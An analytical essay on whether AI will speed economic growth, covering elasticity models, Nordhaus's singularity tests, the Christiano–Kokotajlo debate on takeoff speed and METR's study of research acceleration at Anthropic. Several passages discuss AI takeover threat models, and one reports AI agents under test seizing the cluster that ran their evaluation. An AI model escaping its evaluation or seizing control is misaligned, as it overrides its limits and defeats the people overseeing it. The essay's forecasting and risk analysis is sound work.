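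Erdil and Besiroglu (2023), in *Explosive growth from AI automation*, ask whether AI could make the economy grow about ten times faster, as the Industrial Revolution did. They give three reasons why it might:

1. Companies can build AI workers as they build machines. Doubling both doubles output, and the larger workforce also finds more ideas, so output more than doubles.
2. The AI workforce could grow much faster than any human population.
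3. Automating many tasks within a few years would raise output sharply during those years.

They also consider nine objections, including regulation, production bottlenecks, the difficulty of making AI do what people want, and slow automation. They conclude that none decisively rules out explosive growth, but that nobody should be highly confident in it. The outcome depends largely on how strictly governments regulate AI and how quickly the economy can add energy and capital.

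In *Artificial Intelligence and Economic Growth*, Aghion, Jones and Jones (2018) emphasise bottlenecks, suggesting that growth may depend less on what we do well than on "what is essential and yet hard to improve". Their models still allow explosive growth if AI fully automates the production of both goods and ideas.

### Why slow tasks hold output back

Suppose a translator spends 30 minutes drafting each document and 30 minutes checking it. If AI makes drafting 100 times faster, a document takes 30.3 minutes instead of 60, so the translator finishes 1.98 times as many. Even instant drafting could only double her output. If a colleague did the checking and had no spare time, output wouldn't rise until someone else learned to check.

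The elasticity of substitution, *σ*, measures how easily one input can replace another. If machine time becomes 1% cheaper relative to human time, businesses use *σ*% more of it for each hour of human work. In the translator's case *σ* is zero, because every document needs both drafting and checking. When *σ* is below 1, an input's share of spending falls as it gets cheaper, and no amount of it can make up for a shortage of the other. When *σ* is above 1, the cheaper input's share grows and can eventually account for most of the spending.

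Jones and Tonetti (2026), in *Past Automation and Future A.I*, use this idea to calculate what happens if some tasks become infinitely productive while everything else stays the same. If those tasks make up a share *s* of costs and *σ* is below 1, output is multiplied by

(1 / (1 − s))^(σ / (1 − σ))

The next table applies the formula to three cases. Cognitive labour is roughly a third of GDP if it receives half of all pay.

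| Tasks that become infinitely productive | σ = 0.3 | σ = 0.5 | σ = 0.75 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Software (2% of costs) | 1.01 times | 1.02 times | 1.06 times |
| All cognitive labour (one-third) | 1.19 times | 1.5 times | 3.4 times |
| Everything but 5% of costs | 3.6 times | 20 times | 8,000 times |

Conversable Economist's *Growth Effects of AI Modest for a Decade or Two at Least* (2026) also reports a 19% gain, from a later article by Jones, but describes AI as replacing half of all inputs instead of a third. A 19% gain from replacing half would fit an elasticity of 0.2.

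Jones and Tonetti prefer an elasticity of substitution between tasks of 0.3. A review of many studies found the same average for capital and labour, though some recent estimates are between 0.4 and 0.7. They argue that the elasticity between tasks must be lower than the one between capital and labour, because businesses can also replace labour with capital by moving whole tasks from people to machines. The share of US business income that goes to owners of computers is further evidence of a low elasticity. It fell from about 4.3% around 2000 to 3.0%, even though chips have 50 million times as many transistors as in the 1970s.

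The 19% gain from automating cognitive labour is probably too low as a long-run estimate, because it leaves out anything the displaced workers would go on to produce. If they all moved to the remaining human tasks and did them as well as the people already there, output would rise by about 48% with an elasticity of 0.3, and new investment could raise it further. But retraining half the workforce would take years, so 19% may be closer to the immediate effect.

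### From faster coding to finished software

Programming provides a direct test, since AI has sped up one part of the work far more than the rest. *Writing Code vs. Shipping Code* (Demirer, Musolff and Yang, 2026) studied more than 100,000 developers on GitHub, where programmers store and share code. It compared how work changed for developers who started using AI tools and for similar developers who didn't.

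Tools that complete lines of code raised the number of code changes developers submitted by 40%. The cumulative gain was 140% with coding agents that work alongside the programmer, and 180% with agents that work on their own. But according to MIT Sloan's summary, this extra code led to only 50% more projects and 30% more releases. Quartz (2026) also reports a large gap for the same research, but its figures are 741% more lines of code and 20% more releases, perhaps because it uses different measures.

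Demirer and colleagues blame human bottlenecks and estimate an elasticity of substitution of 0.25 between AI and human effort. As a rough illustration, we can treat code changes and all other work as the two inputs to a release. With that elasticity, and with coding at about 57% of the cost, a 180% rise in code changes produces 30% more releases. Even infinitely fast coding would then raise releases by only 33%, unless companies moved programmers to other work or AI sped up that work too.

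The effect on users was smaller still. Four app marketplaces had moderately more new apps, but people's total use of apps didn't increase. More software therefore doesn't automatically mean more value, although new apps may take time to find users, and many companies write software only for their own use.

### Jones and Tonetti's forecast

To forecast growth, Jones and Tonetti first estimate how much automation contributed in the past. They had ChatGPT list tasks that US industries have needed throughout the period and estimate how far machines had taken them over in each decade. For the private business sector, machines' share of tasks rose from 33% in 1950 to 81% in 2023, so machines took over about 1.7% of the remaining human tasks each year.

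Combined with official productivity data, these estimates imply that machines improved at their tasks at least 3.6 percentage points a year faster than people improved at theirs. If businesses had automated no new tasks after 1950, TFP would have grown 87% less since then, even with machines improving as quickly as they did. These results depend heavily on ChatGPT's estimates. If machines actually took over tasks half as fast as estimated, the 3.6-point minimum would fall to 0.1.

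Jones and Tonetti then simulate a future in which new ideas make machines better, better machines take over more tasks, and the extra output pays for more research. Ideas also get harder to find, so each time the stock of ideas doubles, research spending has to rise eightfold to keep it growing at the same rate.

| | Machines improve as in business generally | Machines everywhere improve as in the computer industry |
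|---|---|---|
| Machines' lead over people in yearly improvement | 3.6 points | 9.5 points |
| Growth at the start | 2.0% | 4.2% |
| Later growth | 2.5% by 2075 | Over 6% by 2030, nearly 10% by 2040 |
| Income per person | 13% above its old trend in 2060 | Infinite before 2060 if machines can take over every task |

*A.I. and Our Economic Future* (Jones, 2026), a set of slides for a May 2026 talk, raises the faster forecast to 13% annual growth by 2040. At that rate, output would double in less than six years. But US output grew by only 2.1% over the year to mid-2026, so the economy has not yet started on that path. Jones and Tonetti regard the faster and slower forecasts as extremes and expect something in between.

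They also calculate the strength of the feedback, which plays the same role as loop gain. It is 2.06 in the faster version and 0.95 in the slower one. The slower economy would eventually grow by about 19% a year, but it approaches that rate so gradually that little changes for decades.

Jones and Tonetti modelled three long-run outcomes for the slower version, and the three growth paths are indistinguishable for the next 75 years. If machines eventually do every task, growth explodes. If people must always do 3% of tasks, growth eventually falls to 0.5% a year, the rate at which people get better at their own work. In the middle case, the human share shrinks towards zero without reaching it, and growth keeps rising slowly.

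Jones says in the abstract of the paper that growth can accelerate only after machines have taken over the vast majority of slow tasks. Jones adds that risks could arrive sooner, because damage to one essential part of a system can stop the whole system. For example, someone could attack banks with AI that writes excellent code, long before such AI had much effect on GDP.

### When AI takes over the slow tasks

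Jones and Tonetti's prediction of slow growth depends on people continuing to do some essential work. Bayesian Investor replies in the blog post *Weak Links and Limits to Economic Growth* (2026) that human limits stop mattering once AI and robots can do that work too. The blogger expects robots to match typical human workers around the end of this decade and the economy to be growing by at least 30% a year by 2040. Energy and other physical inputs would then be the main bottlenecks.

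The disagreement is mostly about robots. Jones and Tonetti expect that for several decades people will keep some jobs, such as rewiring an old building or looking after a confused patient at night. The blogger thinks AI will outperform people by about 2030 at any of these tasks that growth requires. This forecast is based largely on how quickly AI has improved on tests of coding and other cognitive skills.

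Coding progress is weak evidence about physical work, because a program can test its own code thousands of times and a failed test does little harm. A robot that makes a mistake with live wiring can't simply try again. Jones cites self-driving cars, which are still spreading slowly more than 20 years after the US defence research agency's 2005 race for robot vehicles. But the blogger is right that Jones and Tonetti's data end between 2017 and 2023, so a recent change in AI's abilities would barely affect their estimates.

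Coey (2026), in *Why Economists and AI optimists talk past each other*, objects that new ideas in the model improve machines at all tasks at once. Real companies would concentrate on the worst bottlenecks, where an improvement is worth most. Coey also objects that the model has only one stock of ideas, so AI methods can't improve faster than other knowledge and the model can't produce a software-led takeoff.

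Coey suggests adding digital workers, whose numbers could grow much faster than the human workforce. He admits that proposing such changes is far easier than building a model with them. Until someone builds one, Jones and Tonetti's results are more useful for estimating how automation would affect GDP than how fast AI itself could improve.

### Nordhaus's tests for an economic singularity

In *Are We Approaching an Economic Singularity?* (2021), the economist William Nordhaus looked for signs that should appear before growth explodes. He used "singularity" to mean a point after which rapid progress in computing makes the whole economy grow faster and faster.

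In Nordhaus's theory, growth depends on how easily information technology can replace everything else. If the elasticity of substitution in production is above 1, businesses rely more and more on the inputs that improve fastest, and growth can rise without limit. If it is below 1, even very rapid progress in computing eventually adds little to growth. Consumers could also raise growth by spending a larger share of their money on fast-improving products, but Nordhaus shows that this alone can't produce a singularity.

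Overcoming Bias' *Failed Singularity Model* describes a simulation in which technology makes capital 10% more productive each year and the elasticity of substitution between capital and labor is 1.25. Growth accelerates even though the pace of innovation never changes. A simplified calculation shows why signs of the acceleration appear early. If capital receives a third of income, its 10% improvement adds 3.3 points to yearly growth. With an elasticity of 1.25, capital's share rises to half after about 35 years, and the same improvement then adds 5 points. With an elasticity of 0.8, capital's share falls to 17% over the same period, and the improvement adds only 1.7 points.

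Nordhaus tested the consumer side with US data on 89 types of spending since 1929. If people could easily switch to products that were getting cheaper, those products should have gained a larger share of spending. They generally lost share, which was evidence against an approaching singularity.

Nordhaus tests production by checking whether the changes in the simulation also appear in economic data. Productivity growth should accelerate, but it was slowing when he wrote, according to *Are we approaching the singularity?*, a summary on an online forum. Capital's share of income should also rise towards 100%. Overcoming Bias reports that in an early version of the paper, the data moved in the opposite direction to four of his six predictions. He concluded that a singularity was not near, which the forum summary interprets as not before 2100.

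The next table updates these two measures and adds two others that follow from the same theory.

| Measure | Expected before a singularity | US data |
|---|---|---|
| Growth of output per hour | Accelerates | 2.2% a year since the end of 2019, equal to the average since 1947 |
| Capital's share of business income | Rises towards 100% | 33% in 2000, 42% in 2023 |
| Computers' share of business income | Rises | About 4.3% around 2000, 3.0% most recently |
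| Growth of real hourly pay | Accelerates | About 0.7% over the latest year |

The pay figure is a rough calculation from the 2.1% rise in output per hour, the 2.4% rise in labour costs per unit of output and consumer price inflation of 3.8%. Real pay should accelerate in Nordhaus's model because improving capital makes workers more valuable, even while their share of income shrinks.

Only capital's share has moved in the expected direction. If it kept rising at its 2000–2023 rate, it would not reach 80% until about 2120. Most of the rise happened before generative AI existed, so AI can't have caused it.

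AI could have contributed to the later fall in labour's share, but wages lagging behind prices could also explain it. AI developers' revenue is too small to explain much of the fall. Even if every dollar came from American customers, OpenAI's and Anthropic's combined revenue would equal only about 0.35% of US output. The evidence for AI's role would be stronger if labour's share had fallen more since 2022 in industries that use AI heavily than in similar industries that don't.

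The figure for computers mostly predates the data-centre boom and may soon rise. To earn a 10% return on their spending from 2025 to 2027, the hyperscalers would need the assets they bought to bring in about $556 billion a year after operating costs. That is 1.8% of US output, enough in principle to lift computers' share above its peak in the internet boom. The real rise would be smaller, since some of the spending goes on buildings, foreign sites and replacements for old equipment.

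Jones and Tonetti's model suggests that these tests may not give much warning. Automation raises capital's share of income, but cheaper and better machines lower it, and these effects can cancel out. In the middle version of their slow forecast, capital's share stays near 36% while growth gradually rises. Growth can also explode with an elasticity of only 0.3 if machines eventually take over every task. Nordhaus's theory doesn't include this possibility because it assumes that information technology replaces other inputs in general, rather than taking over tasks one by one.

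### Why measured growth may lag behind AI

Companies often have to reorganise before a new technology raises output. Suppose 100 employees produce 100 units of output, and ten of them spend a year redesigning the work around AI. Output falls to 90 units, so measured productivity drops by 10%. The next year all 100 return to production and make 120 units. Measured productivity rises by 33%, although the company is only 20% more productive than when it started.

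Economists call this pattern the productivity J-curve. Statisticians count the ten employees' hours but not the value of the new methods they developed, so measured growth is too low while companies reorganise and too high afterwards. Companies would have to move an extra 1% of all working hours into uncounted preparation to lower measured US productivity growth by one percentage point in one year. That is equivalent to more than a million full-time workers, so the J-curve could hide a modest gain from AI more easily than an enormous one.

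Adoption can also take decades. Jones estimates that electricity and computers each took about 50 years to change the economy. US income per person has grown by about 2% a year for 150 years, a period that included both technologies as well as engines, antibiotics and the internet. Jones suggests that such inventions may have kept growth from slowing, and AI could be the next to do so. AI can spread faster than electricity did because most offices already have the computers and internet connections it needs, but a hospital still can't hand its night shift to AI just because the software is available.

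The way statisticians calculate growth can also reduce AI's apparent effect, because they weight each product's growth by its share of spending. Suppose a service makes up 2% of spending, AI lowers its price by 99%, and people use 20 times as much of it. Its share of spending falls to about 0.4%. If use later grows by 50%, that adds only 0.2 percentage points to total growth, instead of the 1 point it would have added at its original share.

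This isn't a mistake, because people usually value the last few uses of a very cheap service much less than the first. But GDP leaves out any value customers get above the price they pay. If a free chatbot writes a letter that a lawyer would have charged $200 to write, GDP falls by $200 unless the lawyer finds other paid work, even though the client is better off. Coey (2025) argues that total growth can therefore be slow even while large parts of the economy change radically and living standards improve greatly. Conversable Economist similarly argues that if AI research gave people decades of extra healthy life, the benefit could far exceed any change in GDP.

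### What economists expect

Surveys suggest that most economists expect AI to improve quickly without causing explosive growth. The Forecasting Research Institute's *Forecasting the Economic Effects of AI* describes a survey, conducted between October 2025 and February 2026, of 69 leading economists, 52 AI industry and policy experts, 38 unusually accurate forecasters and 401 members of the public.

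The working paper *Forecasting the Economic Effects of AI* reports that the median person in every group surveyed, including employees of AI companies, forecast US growth of 2.5% a year. It puts typical government and private forecasts at 2.0% over the medium term and 1.7% over the long term. After five years, an economy growing at 2.5% a year would be only about 2.5% larger than one growing at 2.0%.

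The median person in each group expected substantial advances in AI by 2030, so these modest forecasts don't come mainly from doubts about the technology. InvestmentNews' *Economists expect AI to lift growth, but not transform it* (2026) reports that the average economist saw a 61% chance of moderate or rapid progress by that year. Asked about a rapid scenario, in which AI surpasses people at many cognitive and physical tasks, experts expected substantial economic effects. But all of them answered before the spring of 2026, when Anthropic's revenue more than doubled in one quarter.

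## Whether quiet growth statistics count against a fast takeoff

World output is still growing by roughly 3% a year. Some people conclude that AI far beyond human ability must be a long way off, because if it were close, weaker systems would already have made the economy grow faster. Others think AI could reach that level before growth changes at all. Christiano and Kokotajlo set out both sides of this dispute before there was much evidence, and a report on progress inside Anthropic has now made it more urgent.

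### Christiano's case that growth comes first

Christiano argued in 2018 that AI would transform the economy before it far exceeded people. His case has three premises:

1. Somebody will build somewhat weaker AI before anybody builds the strongest kind, because many organisations are trying and a slightly worse version is easier to make.
2. The weaker AI will be nearly as useful as the strongest kind, and so worth an enormous amount.
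3. Businesses will have time to adopt it widely before the strongest kind arrives.

If all of this is right, growth should speed up years before AI becomes far more capable than people, so a year of ordinary growth in world output is evidence that such AI isn't close.

Developers have sold a long series of gradually improving models, so weaker AI has come first. But this stage might not last long. Kokotajlo describes a possible future in which the most important skills are closely related, so AI soon goes from doing everything badly and expensively to doing it well and cheaply.

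It is less clear that weaker AI is nearly as useful. A taxi that drives itself everywhere except in snow still needs a driver on call all winter, and much of the saving comes only once it can handle snow too. Many jobs are like this because slow tasks hold back output. AI's economic value could therefore jump near the end even if its ability rises smoothly. But companies can work around a system's weaknesses, for example by running the taxis only in warm cities.

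Businesses may also have too little time to adapt, because they can take years to reorganise and developers use their newest models themselves before selling them. If those models speed up research enough, a stronger one could be ready before customers have finished adopting the last. The faster research would barely show up in GDP, because statisticians generally value the research a company does for itself at what it costs. A team that makes twice as many discoveries for the same pay and computing bill adds nothing extra to GDP until customers buy the results.

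Competition limits how long developers can keep models to themselves. A developer that holds back its best model may lose customers to a rival, and it needs their money to buy chips. But a short delay matters more when progress is fast. If progress becomes twice as fast, a four-month delay in releasing a model conceals as much progress as an eight-month delay did before.

### Kokotajlo's case that growth can come too late

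Kokotajlo gave the opposing case in 2020, in *Against GDP as a metric for AI timelines and takeoff speeds*. He cares most about a "point of no return", when people lose most of their ability to reduce the risks from AI. This could happen before AI exceeds people at everything. His argument has four premises:

1. Faster growth would be an effect of new AI abilities and would come some time after them.
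2. A point of no return would also be an effect of AI abilities, but perhaps of different ones, such as skill at politics or war.
3. AI could have those abilities while still costing too much to replace ordinary workers.
4. Taking power could need less time than designing, building and selling the products that would speed up growth.

Kokotajlo concludes only that the point of no return could come before growth accelerates, perhaps years before, and he accepts that it could also come later.

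The long delays before electricity and computers changed the economy support the idea that growth lags behind ability. The claim about different abilities is more disputable. There are many more ways to be useful than to seize power, so one might expect at least some extra growth before AI can seize power. Kokotajlo answers that faster growth might require automating, say, 30% of human tasks, and that those tasks could easily include everything needed for a takeover.

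The economy is far below that level. By Davidson's rough valuation, OpenAI's and Anthropic's combined revenue equals about 0.2% of the value of cognitive tasks. If customers got ten times as much value as they paid for, the share would still be only about 2%. Anyone who thinks a point of no return is near must expect AI's abilities to be far ahead of its use, or expect a takeover to need only a few of those abilities.

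Kokotajlo imagines an AI that costs a million dollars a day to run, which might be worthwhile for a political faction but not for a bank replacing its clerks. The example doesn't fit 2026 very well, because developers sell access to very capable models cheaply. But they could still use far more computing power on one problem than any ordinary customer would pay for.

Kokotajlo points out that Cortés conquered Mexico in two years. By 1700 European powers ruled most of the Americas and dominated the oceans, yet growth in world output didn't pick up much until around 1850. Power shifted long before growth did in this case, but Kokotajlo warns against relying on the example. Unlike the conquerors, an AI would at first depend on chips and electricity that its opponents controlled.

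He also describes two scenarios in which economic growth could fail to reflect takeoff speed. In the first, businesses take so long to adopt useful AI that world growth jumps from 3% to 300% a year without a period of 30% growth in between, even though research and products had given people years of warning. In the second, a government takes over the country's main computing centres and quickly builds human-level AI that costs $10,000 per hour of thought. The AI soon outmanoeuvres its opponents, but it is too expensive to transform the economy at once. World output then doubles over four years before it doubles in one, so this counts as a slow takeoff under Christiano's test.

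### What ordinary growth rules out

In 2020, people told Kokotajlo that anyone who saw a 50% chance of transformative AI by 2032 should also see nearly a 50% chance of world output growing by 8% a year by 2025. Actual growth was about 3%, so by their reasoning transformative AI by 2032 should now look very unlikely. Kokotajlo rejected that reasoning, so the figure doesn't count against his view. It doesn't confirm his view either, because a theory that allows growth to change before, during or after a takeoff can't gain much support from any particular growth figure.

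Ordinary growth counts heavily against a gradual takeoff that finishes soon. If world output first doubles within a single year in 2029, the takeoff is slow by Christiano's test only if output also doubled over the four years from 2025 to 2028. If output grew by about 3% a year in 2025 and 2026, it would have to grow by about 37% a year in 2027 and 2028. If the one-year doubling comes in 2040 instead, growth doesn't need to speed up until the mid-2030s.

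So if a takeoff ends within the next few years, today's quiet statistics make it more likely to be fast by this test. But we would also expect quiet statistics if no takeoff is coming for decades. We need evidence from outside the national accounts to judge which is more plausible.

Kokotajlo suggested judging takeoff by what happens before the first potential point of no return, such as whether there are small failures to learn from, widespread alarm and several competing developers. By this standard, 2026 already has some features of a slow takeoff. Several companies have capable models, and *One of AI's most careful thinkers finally sounds the alarm* (Christiano and Wiblin, 2026) discusses a serious failure in which AI agents that OpenAI was testing took over the cluster running their evaluation. A takeover can still be sudden if nobody acts on such warnings.

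### Progress inside Anthropic

METR staff worked at Anthropic from 12 August to 29 October 2026, studying how much AI speeds up the company's research. *Independent Assessment of AI R&D Acceleration at Anthropic in October 2026*, published on 5 November, tests whether AI capability can accelerate inside a developer while national growth statistics show nothing unusual.

METR measured the pace of progress using AECI, Anthropic's own version of the Epoch Capabilities Index (ECI), and included models that the company hadn't released. It compared how quickly scores had risen since October 2025 with how quickly they had risen before. To look for the causes, it then examined data on training compute, algorithms, staff numbers and the use of AI, and interviewed about 15 employees.

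AECI scores rose 1.9 times as fast after October 2025 as before, with a 95% confidence interval of 1.5 to 2.8. Mowshowitz's *AI R&D Is Accelerating Towards Potential RSI in 2027* quotes METR's overall judgement that Anthropic is improving its models on well-specified tasks at around twice the old rate. METR wouldn't be surprised if the true figure were closer to 1.3 or 3 times.

The estimate depends on which models METR includes. Bot Mutiny's *METR Estimates Anthropic Is Improving Its Models About Twice as Fast* (2026) gives a range of 1.1 to 2.9 across different ways of analysing the data, and 1.4 when METR includes models from all developers. METR says the lower figure may be because Anthropic's older models were better than their scores indicated, or because its models are less closely tuned to benchmarks than other companies' are.

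Anthropic had published an estimate of 1.7 with its model Haiku 5.5. Infobae's *Anthropic no ha puesto freno a la IA* (2026) explains that METR got a higher figure because it added newer, unreleased models. Mowshowitz notes that someone who saw only the public models could instead argue that ability jumped once and that progress before and after the jump was at the old pace. A single jump and a lasting acceleration are hard to tell apart after only a year.

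METR guesses that AI causes perhaps 80% of the current acceleration. If progress is 1.9 times the old rate, the increase is 0.9, and 80% of that is about 0.7, so AI alone would raise the pace to about 1.7 times the old rate. If the true acceleration were 1.3 or 3 times, the same share would give about 1.2 or 2.6 times.

METR is confident that faster growth in training compute wasn't the cause. But the 80% figure is a judgement, and other causes probably played a large part when progress first sped up in late 2025. In April 2026, Epoch AI's *Have AI Capabilities Accelerated?* found strong evidence of acceleration on three of four public measures and attributed it to reasoning models. So a new method can speed up progress even if AI does little of the research.

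Anthropic's employees reported much larger effects on their own work. In informal polls, users of its most capable internal model said on average that it made them about 12 times as productive, according to The Indian Express' *How is Anthropic using AI to speed up its own development?*. That was double what staff had reported a few months earlier with another model. METR treated these answers as very weak evidence, partly because employees put little effort into them.

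Even if the employees were right, the company wouldn't be improving its models 12 times as fast, because AI can't speed up some of the work. For example, if half the time needed to improve a model was spent waiting for experiments, doing the other half 12 times as fast would make the whole process only 1.85 times as fast.

METR's estimate can also be used to gauge how strongly AI feeds back into AI research. In the formula for loop gain, an amplification of 1.7 corresponds to a gain of about 0.4, well below the 1 at which acceleration sustains itself. This assumes that the gain is constant and that the loop has had time to reach its full effect. If AI's contribution is still growing quickly, the gain could already be higher. So the report is evidence that AI speeds up research substantially, but not that the speed-up has become self-sustaining.

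### The missing evidence

Anthropic had the right to redact any non-public information, and it removed most of the evidence METR had found most useful. Mowshowitz reports that the full document was about 100 pages long and that Anthropic redacted the analysis of bottlenecks. METR could disclose that Anthropic had made redactions and whether its findings depended on the redacted material.

Sam McCandlish, one of Anthropic's founders, defended the redactions in a statement in ETV Bharat's *Anthropic Is Rapidly Accelerating AI Development Amid Slowdown Calls* (2026). He wrote that the details were commercially sensitive and could help other developers go faster, but acknowledged that removing them makes METR's work harder to check.

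METR didn't see signs of any bottleneck in algorithms, computing power or data that would stop progress in the next 12 months. This matters if it's right, because bottlenecks are one of the main reasons to doubt a software-led takeoff. But METR says its understanding of bottlenecks changed several times during the investigation. Outsiders can't examine its reasoning or tell whether the redacted evidence would persuade someone who began with different views.

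METR took no payment and had reason to be sceptical. According to a German translation of its summary on uncutnews.ch, it had thought a marked acceleration would be surprising, because research has diminishing returns and depends on more computing power. Most of the staff who worked on the project now believe the pace has roughly doubled, but they still disagree. They also warn that AECI measures tasks that are easy to check and may exaggerate progress on other work. Anthropic's earlier progress may also have been unusually slow, which would make the recent pace look more impressive.

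Anthropic's earlier public statement was also more cautious than its private one. In August it said that AI didn't yet speed up its research by a factor of two. *Twice as Fast, Mostly Redacted* (Brinsa, 2026) reports that in the private version, Anthropic's central estimate was just below two, and it considered a higher true figure plausible. METR calculated a factor of 1.97 from one of the company's leading indicators. In a separate *Review of the "Risks from automated R&D" section in Anthropic's Risk Report* (2026), METR agreed that the July models posed little risk of catastrophe, but thought they might already have crossed Anthropic's early warning threshold.

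The report supports Kokotajlo's view that economic statistics can miss important changes inside a laboratory, but it doesn't show that those changes will soon lead to a point of no return. METR learned that AI was speeding up research mainly by assisting people, though there were signs it would soon do more on its own.

The acceleration can be reconciled with Anthropic's slower revenue growth in the third quarter. Between July and October, Anthropic finished training three of the models METR examined. Customers can't buy models before they are released, so any effect on sales would come later.

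### The forecasts of November 2026

METR's report led the AI Futures Project to forecast much earlier dates. In *Q3.5 Timelines Update*, Lifland, Halstead and colleagues (2026) now all expect a Superhuman AI Researcher in 2027, unless developers deliberately slow down. A Superhuman AI Researcher is so good at research that a company would rather rely on it alone than on the best human researchers without AI. They also give a 35% to 65% chance that AI able to automate all white-collar work will arrive before 2028.

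In August, even Kokotajlo gave only a 50% chance of a Superhuman AI Researcher before 2029, and Lifland's median was around 2030. They now calculate that AI's effect on the pace of research is five months ahead of the *AI 2027* scenario. In August they thought it was far behind.

One of several methods used to estimate when the Superhuman AI Researcher will arrive is to extend the trend in "research taste", or skill at choosing ideas and experiments worth pursuing.

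| Method | Date |
|---|---|
| Extending recent progress in research taste | July or September 2027 |
| Extending employees' estimates of how much AI speeds them up | Mid-2028 |
| Extending the automation of research tasks at Anthropic | Late 2027 |
| Extending the growing effect of each ECI point on research | July or December 2027 |
| Davidson's simple model of a software-led takeoff | 2027 |
| The project's full model, if AI speeds up progress by 1.7 times | February 2027 |

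These dates are less independent than they look, because several methods use Anthropic's data or its employees' impressions. Davidson's model gives 2027 only if we assume a software-led takeoff happens. The full model gives a later date than February 2027 when Lifland and colleagues also assume that AI had sped up progress by a factor of only 1.2 in May.

There is also a problem with feeding METR's result into a model that had considered it very unlikely. In August, even the most aggressive version of the model gave less than a 4% chance that AI would be speeding up progress by at least 1.7 times in November. Suppose a forecaster trusts that 4%. Suppose also that METR would report such a large effect 80% of the time if it were real and 15% of the time if it weren't. After reading the report, the forecaster should think it real with a probability of

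0.04 × 0.8 / (0.04 × 0.8 + 0.96 × 0.15) ≈ 18%

The 80% and 15% are made up, but they show that someone who believes the old model shouldn't simply accept 1.7. Anyone who doesn't believe the model has to decide which parts are still good enough to forecast 2027. Lifland and colleagues looked for what had gone wrong but couldn't reach strong conclusions.

Christiano also thinks very powerful AI could arrive soon. In an interview on 16 November (Patel 2026, *Paul Christiano*), he gave about a one-in-three chance of superintelligence within a year if developers don't slow down. He said the risk of an AI takeover in that year was more like 10% than 1%, and significantly above 10% if developers went ahead at full speed without precautions. Christiano had recently joined OpenAI's board but was speaking for himself.

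He gave these figures while world growth was still ordinary, so he evidently doesn't regard quiet statistics as strong evidence against superintelligence in the near future. If it arrived within a year and output doubled in the year after that, output would not have completed a four-year doubling first, so the takeoff would be fast by his test. It could still count as slow if the need to build factories and power stations held back output for several years.

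Other well-informed people are more doubtful about 2027. Mowshowitz thinks the chance of a Superhuman AI Researcher in 2027 is below 50%, though not far below, and worries that some people are overreacting to METR's report. Ege Erdil, who co-wrote the study of explosive growth, gives about a 20% chance that an intelligence explosion will produce AI better than any human expert before 2029. Kokotajlo gives it more than 50% (Patel 2026, *AI researchers debate what we should do next*). Erdil's median date for full automation is 2040, but even his 20% chance of a fast takeoff within a few years is high enough for governments to take seriously.

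### Short tasks inside OpenAI and Google

In *The Real World vs the Graphs*, the technology writer Ramez Naam argues that AI is much less useful for real research than benchmarks suggest. He relies on OpenAI and Google figures on how often AI succeeds at their employees' actual tasks. AI succeeded 80% of the time on tasks that would take a person about nine minutes at Google and 16 minutes at OpenAI. Naam adjusted the OpenAI figure upward to account for unclear instructions and faulty tools.

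Forecasters who extrapolate from METR's coding tests and the ECI would expect AI to handle far longer tasks. Naam calculates that their estimates are 33 times too high for OpenAI (about nine hours instead of 16 minutes) and 41 times too high for Google.

Part of the gap comes from how METR measures task length. Its times are for skilled programmers new to the task, and an expert in the field might be up to ten times as fast. Even a tenfold difference would leave OpenAI's tasks about a third as long as expected. The rest of the gap probably exists because instructions in real work are incomplete and success is harder to judge.

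If the gap stayed the same size, it would delay the forecasts without contradicting them. In METR's data, the length of tasks AI can do with 80% success doubles with roughly every five-point gain on the ECI. A 33-fold gap is five doublings, or 25 points, which would take about 20 months at 15 points a year. But Naam finds the gap is growing, because the task length for OpenAI's models rose much more slowly between June and October than the forecasts imply. If that continues, the delay could be much longer.

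The slow growth isn't conclusive either. As AI improves, employees may give it harder and less clearly defined work, which would lower its success rate. The abilities most relevant to AI research are also becoming harder to measure, according to METR's update of 20 November, *AI R&D-relevant model capabilities are improving rapidly* (Kinniment, Shetty and colleagues, 2026).

AI can speed up research even if it often fails. Suppose a researcher gives an AI system a four-hour task that it completes correctly only 30% of the time. If she can check the result in ten minutes, she saves an average of 62 minutes (0.3 × 240 − 10). If checking takes two hours, she loses an average of 48 minutes. So METR's doubling at Anthropic and Naam's 16 minutes at OpenAI can both be right if employees mainly use AI for work they can check quickly.

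Naam also questions how much of Anthropic's acceleration came from AI. The company was partly catching up with its rivals, which is often easier than taking the lead. He cites the economists Alex Imas and Luis Garicano, who find that faster growth in spending and other inputs appears to explain much of the acceleration. METR ruled out only one such input, faster growth in training compute.

Naam's evidence is a good reason to doubt that AI will be doing all the research by 2027. It is weaker evidence about takeoff speed, because if reliability on long, messy tasks is the main obstacle, developers may overcome it gradually or find a method that improves many kinds of work at once.

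### A worked example

Bayes' rule shows how ordinary growth should affect beliefs about takeoff. This example starts by assigning a probability of one-third to each of three possibilities: a gradual takeoff is already under way, a fast takeoff will happen within a few years, and no takeoff will happen for decades. The probabilities below are illustrative.

Suppose that ordinary GDP growth in 2026 had a 50% probability if a gradual takeoff was under way, 95% if a fast takeoff was still to come, and 98% if no takeoff was coming for decades. Because the starting probabilities are equal, each new probability is its own figure divided by the sum of all three. For the gradual takeoff, this is

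0.5 / (0.5 + 0.95 + 0.98) ≈ 21%

In this example, observing ordinary growth raises the probability of a fast takeoff to 39% and of no takeoff to 40%, so it barely helps to distinguish between the two.

Now suppose the steep growth in AI revenue had a 50% probability under either kind of takeoff and 10% if no takeoff was coming for decades. If revenue and GDP growth are independent given each possibility, multiplying the two probabilities gives 0.25, 0.475 and 0.098. Dividing each product by the sum of all three gives 30%, 58% and 12%.

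Much of the result's apparently strong support for a fast takeoff comes from assuming that a gradual one would probably have shown up in GDP by now. Whether it would have depends on how long it has been under way. OpenAI's and Anthropic's revenue is still only about 0.09% of world output, too little to raise total growth noticeably. Someone who thinks a gradual takeoff has barely begun might therefore put the probability of ordinary growth at 90% instead of 50%.

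| | Gradual takeoff under way | Fast takeoff within years | No takeoff for decades |
|---|---|---|---|
| Before any evidence | 33% | 33% | 33% |
| After quiet GDP, with 0.5 for gradual | 21% | 39% | 40% |
| After steep revenue growth as well | 30% | 58% | 12% |
| After quiet GDP, with 0.9 for gradual | 32% | 34% | 35% |
| After steep revenue growth as well | 44% | 46% | 10% |

This one change makes the fast takeoff about as likely as the gradual one, where before it was almost twice as likely. Neither observation now favors either takeoff by much.

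Many useful products sell quickly without leading to anything like a takeoff, so someone might also think that, if there is no takeoff, the probability of steep revenue growth is 30% instead of 10%. With the original GDP figures, the probability of no takeoff would then be 29% instead of 12%.

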